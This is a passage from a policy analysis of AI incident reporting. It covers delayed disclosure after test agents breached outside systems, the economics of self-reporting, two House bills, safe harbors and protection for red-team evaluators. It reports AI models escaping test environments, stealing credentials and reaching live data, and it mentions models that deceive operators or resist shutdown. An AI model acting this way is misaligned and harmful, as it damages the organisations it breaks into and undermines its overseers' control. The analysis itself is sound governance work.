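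A clearer rule could reduce that uncertainty. According to its September account, Anthropic gave METR wide access and allowed its staff to share confidential information with the evaluator, so they had less need to guess which conversations might get them fired. The FTC plans to send demands to other AI organisations. If evaluators are among them, developers' staff might also worry that anything they tell an evaluator could reach the government.

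### The harm from late disclosure

Regulators have good reason to demand faster notice. In the worst of the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July, a model obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in cannot change the passwords or fix the security flaw. The earliest of these intrusions was in April, so at least one organisation may have gone about three months without knowing that a model had been inside its systems.

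Governments had similar complaints. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian health statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Philadelphia police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". A false tip can divert detectives or put an innocent person under suspicion, though this one did neither.

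The published evidence is mostly about risk and doesn't show that the delays led to further attacks or financial losses. But that is a weak reason to tolerate delay, because the affected organisations couldn't look for such losses until somebody told them what had happened. They also had no say in whether a developer tested its models on the open internet.

Much of the delay came before the developers knew anything was wrong. Anthropic took about two months to detect the police tip, and perhaps a week or two more to report it. Reporting it immediately would have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, a developer has to monitor its tests as they run. By the end of August, Anthropic had built a system that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person. Such a system also produces a dated record of every alert, which an investigator could use to show that the company knew of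 a danger and waited.

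## Design choices that make reporting safer than silence

A developer that finds an incident in its own records often knows about it before anyone else, so it can choose to stay silent. Legislators can make silence riskier or reporting safer. Most ways of doing so have drawbacks, such as leaving victims with less evidence or producing more reports that are useless.

### When a company will report

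Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when someone who has done harm will confess. In their model, a person who admits the act pays a penalty, r. A person who stays silent pays a larger penalty, s, but only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. Someone who cares only about expected cost will report if

r ≤ ps.

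If the authorities set the penalty for confessing (r) equal to the chance of detection (p) times the full penalty (s), everyone who commits the act confesses. The expected penalty is the same as before, so the discount doesn't weaken deterrence, and the authorities no longer have to investigate people who have confessed. The discount must be s(1 − p), so it is larger when detection is less likely. Someone with a 50% chance of detection needs a 50% discount to confess, and someone with a 10% chance needs a 90% discount. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to make people report.

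For an AI developer, the cost of reporting also includes lawyers' fees, staff time and lost customers. In an invented example, a model has broken out of a test, and the developer will owe $1 million if anyone proves the incident was the developer's fault. Reporting creates a 30% chance of that and adds $0.5 million in other costs, so its expected cost is 0.3 × $1 million + $0.5 million = $0.8 million. Silence carries a 10% chance that someone finds out and proves fault, so its expected cost is 0.1 × $1 million = $0.1 million.

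Legal protection might cut the chance that a report leads to liability to 5%, and confidentiality might cut the other costs of reporting to $0.1 million. Reporting would then cost $0.15 million. Better detection might double the chance of discovery, which would raise the cost of silence to $0.2 million.

| Rules in force | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Developer's choice |
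|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | Stay silent |
| Protection only | $0.15 million | $0.1 million | Stay silent |
| Better detection only | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | Stay silent |
| Both | $0.15 million | $0.2 million | Report |

Neither change is enough alone in this example, but together they make the developer report. A very large fine could do the same without any protection. At a 10% chance of discovery, the developer would report if hiding the incident cost it more than $8 million. But a fine that large would encourage developers to report trivial events, as Takáts's model predicts for banks, and to avoid looking for incidents.

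The model assumes that one authority sets both penalties and that offenders know what they have done. An American AI developer may face federal agencies, 50 states and private plaintiffs, and no single agency can promise leniency for the others. Developers also often don't know that an incident has happened, which Kaplow and Shavell give as one reason people fail to report. Lower penalties for those who report don't solve this problem.

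### Which events count

A developer that can't tell whether an event is reportable has to guess whether reporting it or staying silent is riskier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) asks for definitions specific enough that every company would apply them the same way. The Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, warns that broad definitions would bury serious reports among trivial ones. The experience of American banks suggests this can happen, but the Forum's members also have an interest in reporting less. California's narrow threshold has so far had the opposite problem of too few reports.

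Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would set much lower thresholds than California's. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in June, would require developers to report a model that tries to deceive its operators, evade oversight or resist shutdown. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but would count stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

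| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Recipient | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce Department |
| Can others use the report against the developer? | Yes | Generally no |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million a day | $2 million a day |

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July bill and shows that it is in committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) shows that the June bill is also in committee.

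The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, but it doesn't define that phrase. A model that leaves its test environment and sends one harmless request to an outside server might or might not count. Regulators could settle many such questions by publishing worked examples of events that count and events that don't. Developers may treat anything not on the list as exempt, though, so regulators would have to update the examples as models change.

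The June bill could produce far too many reports. Besides incidents, it covers any capability that "could materially enable or accelerate" serious cyberattacks. Models have already broken into real companies during tests, so a developer might have to report nearly every new model it trains. The bill would also fine developers for not reporting and protect them when they do, the same combination that leads banks to file defensively. But it directs the Commerce Department to minimise ambiguity and unnecessary burden, so the outcome would depend heavily on the regulations.

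Advance rulings would help with cases the examples don't cover. A developer could describe an event, anonymously if it liked, and get a binding answer from the regulator. Britain's data protection regulator already does something similar informally by telephone. The service would need expert staff, and a developer could use a pending question as an excuse for delay. The regulator could prevent that by requiring the developer to warn anyone in danger without waiting for the answer. Neither bill provides for binding rulings.

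### Near misses

The Forum would leave near-miss reporting to voluntary channels. It fears that broad mandatory rules would discourage companies from sharing early warnings, and that companies would say less wherever speaking up could trigger a duty to report. GovAI instead recommends requiring companies to report near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use.

As a compromise, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a developer to report a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. If a model stole a hospital's passwords and failed to use them only because they had just expired, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's monitoring software had blocked the theft, this clause would not apply. Developers would not have to report every time their safeguards worked,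 but the government would not hear about safeguards that nearly failed.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, which seems the most practical approach for AI. A duty to report is hard to enforce when the event left no trace outside the company, so a mandatory rule for minor near misses would mostly bind honest companies. A purely voluntary system has a similar weakness, since it receives reports mainly from companies that are willing to disclose. Serious near misses should therefore fall under the mandatory rule, even though some developers will break it.

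### Who receives the reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two goals usually require opposite rules. They suggest building a separate system for each goal, as American aviation did when NASA took over pilots' reports from the FAA.

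The FRONTIER Act does little to separate reporting from enforcement. The Commerce Department would receive the reports, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. The bill would not stop attorneys general from also using a report in a consumer protection case. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another July bill, which would give the Department of Homeland Security both incident reports and the power to shut down models.

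It is hard to take the power to suspend a model away from the body that receives reports, because a report that a model is attacking power stations would need action within hours. A recipient separate from the enforcers could pass on such emergencies and keep the other reports to itself. But enforcers would then not see a pattern of careless behaviour in the routine reports, and the government would have to pay for a second group of experts. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, say that a recipient needs good information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. A new agency without enforcement powers may lack several of these.

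Confidentiality reduces the commercial cost of reporting, but it also prevents customers from learning which developers have the most incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from public-records laws. The FRONTIER Act would exempt outside assessors' reports but has no such clause for incident reports, though it would limit access to officials who need to see them. Both bills would allow some sharing of reports. Under the June bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

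Regulators can publish anonymous summaries, and the FRONTIER Act would require one every year from 2028. AI developers are much harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to guess who filed a report. They propose removing names from the versions that go to competitors and outside experts, but not from the government's copy.

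### Limits on how others can use a report

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers the strongest protection of any proposal here. Nobody could use a report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. Governments could use the information to respond to a danger or to punish a breach of the reporting rules, but generally not to regulate the developer or take other enforcement action against it. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still prove the same facts from evidence they obtained independently.

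The protection also covers material a developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. An engineering analysis that the company also used to fix the problem would therefore be open to discovery. A cautious company might write two documents, a frank analysis for the government and a bland one for its engineers. Wider protection would remove this incentive but would also hide more evidence from people harmed by the incident.

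Another approach is to reduce penalties for developers that report promptly. Kolt and colleagues suggest modelling legal safe harbors on those in environmental and financial regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy excludes repeat offences and violations that caused serious harm. These exclusions prevent the worst offenders from escaping punishment but also remove the incentive to report the events regulators most need to hear about. An AI safe harbor could instead exclude deliberate violations and late reports but still offer a smaller reduction in penalties after serious accidents.

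GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors before adopting them widely. A pilot could protect reports about one kind of incident, such as escapes from test environments, and leave the rules for another kind unchanged. If fear of liability keeps developers quiet, reports of the protected kind should rise faster than reports of the other. With so few developers, though, one company's change of policy could distort the result.

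### Early reports and corrections

The Forum argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the company must already know the cause. This is a good argument against requiring a full analysis in three days, but not against requiring a quick warning. A developer can usually say in that time that a model has reached someone else's computer, even if finding out why takes months.

Early reports will sometimes be wrong, and officials may act on the errors. Of the two bills, the FRONTIER Act would let developers amend their reports, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to send important new information as it emerges. The requirement is better because a company with only the option to amend could leave a vague first report uncorrected.

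Companies also need to know that an honest mistake in an early report won't count as deception. The FRONTIER Act excuses reasonable statements that developers make in good faith, but only in the public reports they issue when they release a model. It doesn't protect such statements in incident reports, which developers would have to write much faster. Kolt and colleagues would punish developers for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. That would encourage accuracy, but when a report is due within days, it might also lead lawyers to remove every detail they couldn't confirm.

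### Making silence more costly

Both bills would fine developers for each day they failed to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that hid an incident for 60 days could owe up to $60 million. With a 10% chance of discovery and the maximum fine, the expected cost of silence would be $6 million, far more than the $0.8 million cost of an unprotected report in the example. But courts rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expected to pay only 1% of it when caught, the expected cost of silence would fall to $60,000, and the developer would not report.

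The duty to report would begin only when the developer knew about an incident or had good reason to believe it had happened. Heavy fines for failing to report therefore give developers more reason not to look for incidents. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Legislators could respond by requiring developers to monitor their models, as OpenAI has asked California to do.

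Monitoring helps only if developers keep the records. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. Without such records, an investigator may not be able to tell which company's model broke into a system. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to keep audit reports and passages they remove from public documents, but not the logs of an incident. The June bill would let the Commerce Department subpoena records but doesn't specify which ones a developer must keep. Storing logs costs money and can threaten users' privacy, and the logs could later help plaintiffs. A record-keeping rule that covers every test is less likely to discourage investigation than one that applies only after a company has noticed a problem.

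Regulators can also find incidents themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authorities should most often examine people who say they have done nothing wrong. For AI, this would mean inspecting the logs of developers that file no reports, so that they can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent. But the model leaves people who confess to the most harmful acts unexamined. That goes too far for AI, because after a serious incident the regulator needs to know why it happened as well as who was responsible.

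Reports from other people raise the chance of discovery too. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. An AI regulator could similarly take reports from employees, cloud providers and the organisations that models attack. Some of these reports would be mistaken or malicious, so its staff would have to check them before blaming anyone.

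### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum also designed the system to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

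The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members implemented and used the agreement. The Forum has since explained the rules and said sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but its account gives no count of what members shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies shared embarrassing failures or only information about attackers. The agreement's categories fit a new jailbreak better than a frank account of why a company's test environment was open to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing its tests two days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face, which suggests public disclosure prompted the review.

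Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. This would address a weakness of the government's cyber threat service, which let companies benefit from others' reports without filing any. But a small developer with nothing to contribute might then miss a warning about a flaw in its own model, and the public would bear part of the risk. Urgent warnings should probably go to every developer, and only more detailed research should be reserved for those that contribute.

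### The case against safe harbors

Critics can fairly object that safe harbors protect negligent developers. One might skip an inexpensive safety check, let a model break into a clinic's computers, and then file a report that nobody can use against it. The clinic may need that report to prove its case, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

The effect on deterrence depends on what the developer would have done without protection. In the numerical example, the developer stays silent under the original rules, and an incident costs it $0.1 million on average. With protection and better detection, it reports and pays $0.15 million, so carelessness is more expensive than before, even with the discount for reporting. Better detection alone would raise the cost to $0.2 million, but the developer would still stay silent and nobody would learn from the incident.

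A liability discount for reporting does little good when the incident would have become public anyway. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI came forward, so a discount would have reduced OpenAI's liability while giving the government little information it would not otherwise have learned. A safe harbor can limit such discounts by covering only developers that report before someone else discovers the incident.

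Supporters of use protection reply that victims lose only the report and can still prove the facts from other sources. That is not always possible. A company whose servers a model attacked may have its own logs, but those logs will not show whether the developer ignored an earlier warning. Neither bill requires a developer to notify the organisations its models have harmed. Legislators could answer much of the objection by protecting a report only if the developer promptly warned the victims and preserved the original logs so the victims could request them in court.

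The June bill's protection is also broader than pilots' protection, which doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The bill has no exception for deliberate misconduct or serious injury, so if a report revealed that executives had knowingly released a dangerous model, prosecutors would have to prove it without the report. Such broad protection may be necessary to get a confession from a company that would otherwise not be caught, but it is hard to justify when people have died and the company would have been investigated anyway. The case for use protection is therefore strongest for near misses, because no victim would be deprived of evidence.

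### Protection for outside evaluators

Outside researchers can find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not look for. But researchers who test a model without permission may break the developer's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The developer can then close their accounts or sue them.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, and to stop suspending those researchers' accounts. They also suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, because a developer deciding alone could grant access only to researchers it expected to be friendly. The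 main risk is that criminals would pose as researchers, so any safe harbor needs a way to check who people are and what they did.

Government policy has removed only some of the legal risk. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. On that view, changing copyright law would do little for researchers, who need promises from developers or a new statute.

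Developers have since given some outside evaluators access, but the developers set the terms. OpenAI, for example, limited what METR and Redwood Research could investigate. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission has to accept such limits or go without access.

The FRONTIER Act would give some evaluators a legal right of access. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors and give them access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Assessors' reports would have to describe any significant limits on that access. After a critical safety incident, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment, which would partly provide the independent investigations that GovAI wants.

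The bill also protects these assessors from lawsuits if a model they assessed later causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might risk assessing a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But an assessor that carelessly missed an obvious danger would owe the victims nothing, and its main risk would be losing its licence. An academic who tested the same model without a licence would get no protection.

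Licensed assessors could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer's employees might therefore be careful about what they told an assessor. An earlier draft included whistleblower protections, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, but the bill that Obernolte introduced does not include them. An employee who gave an assessor damaging information would have to rely on other laws for protection against dismissal.
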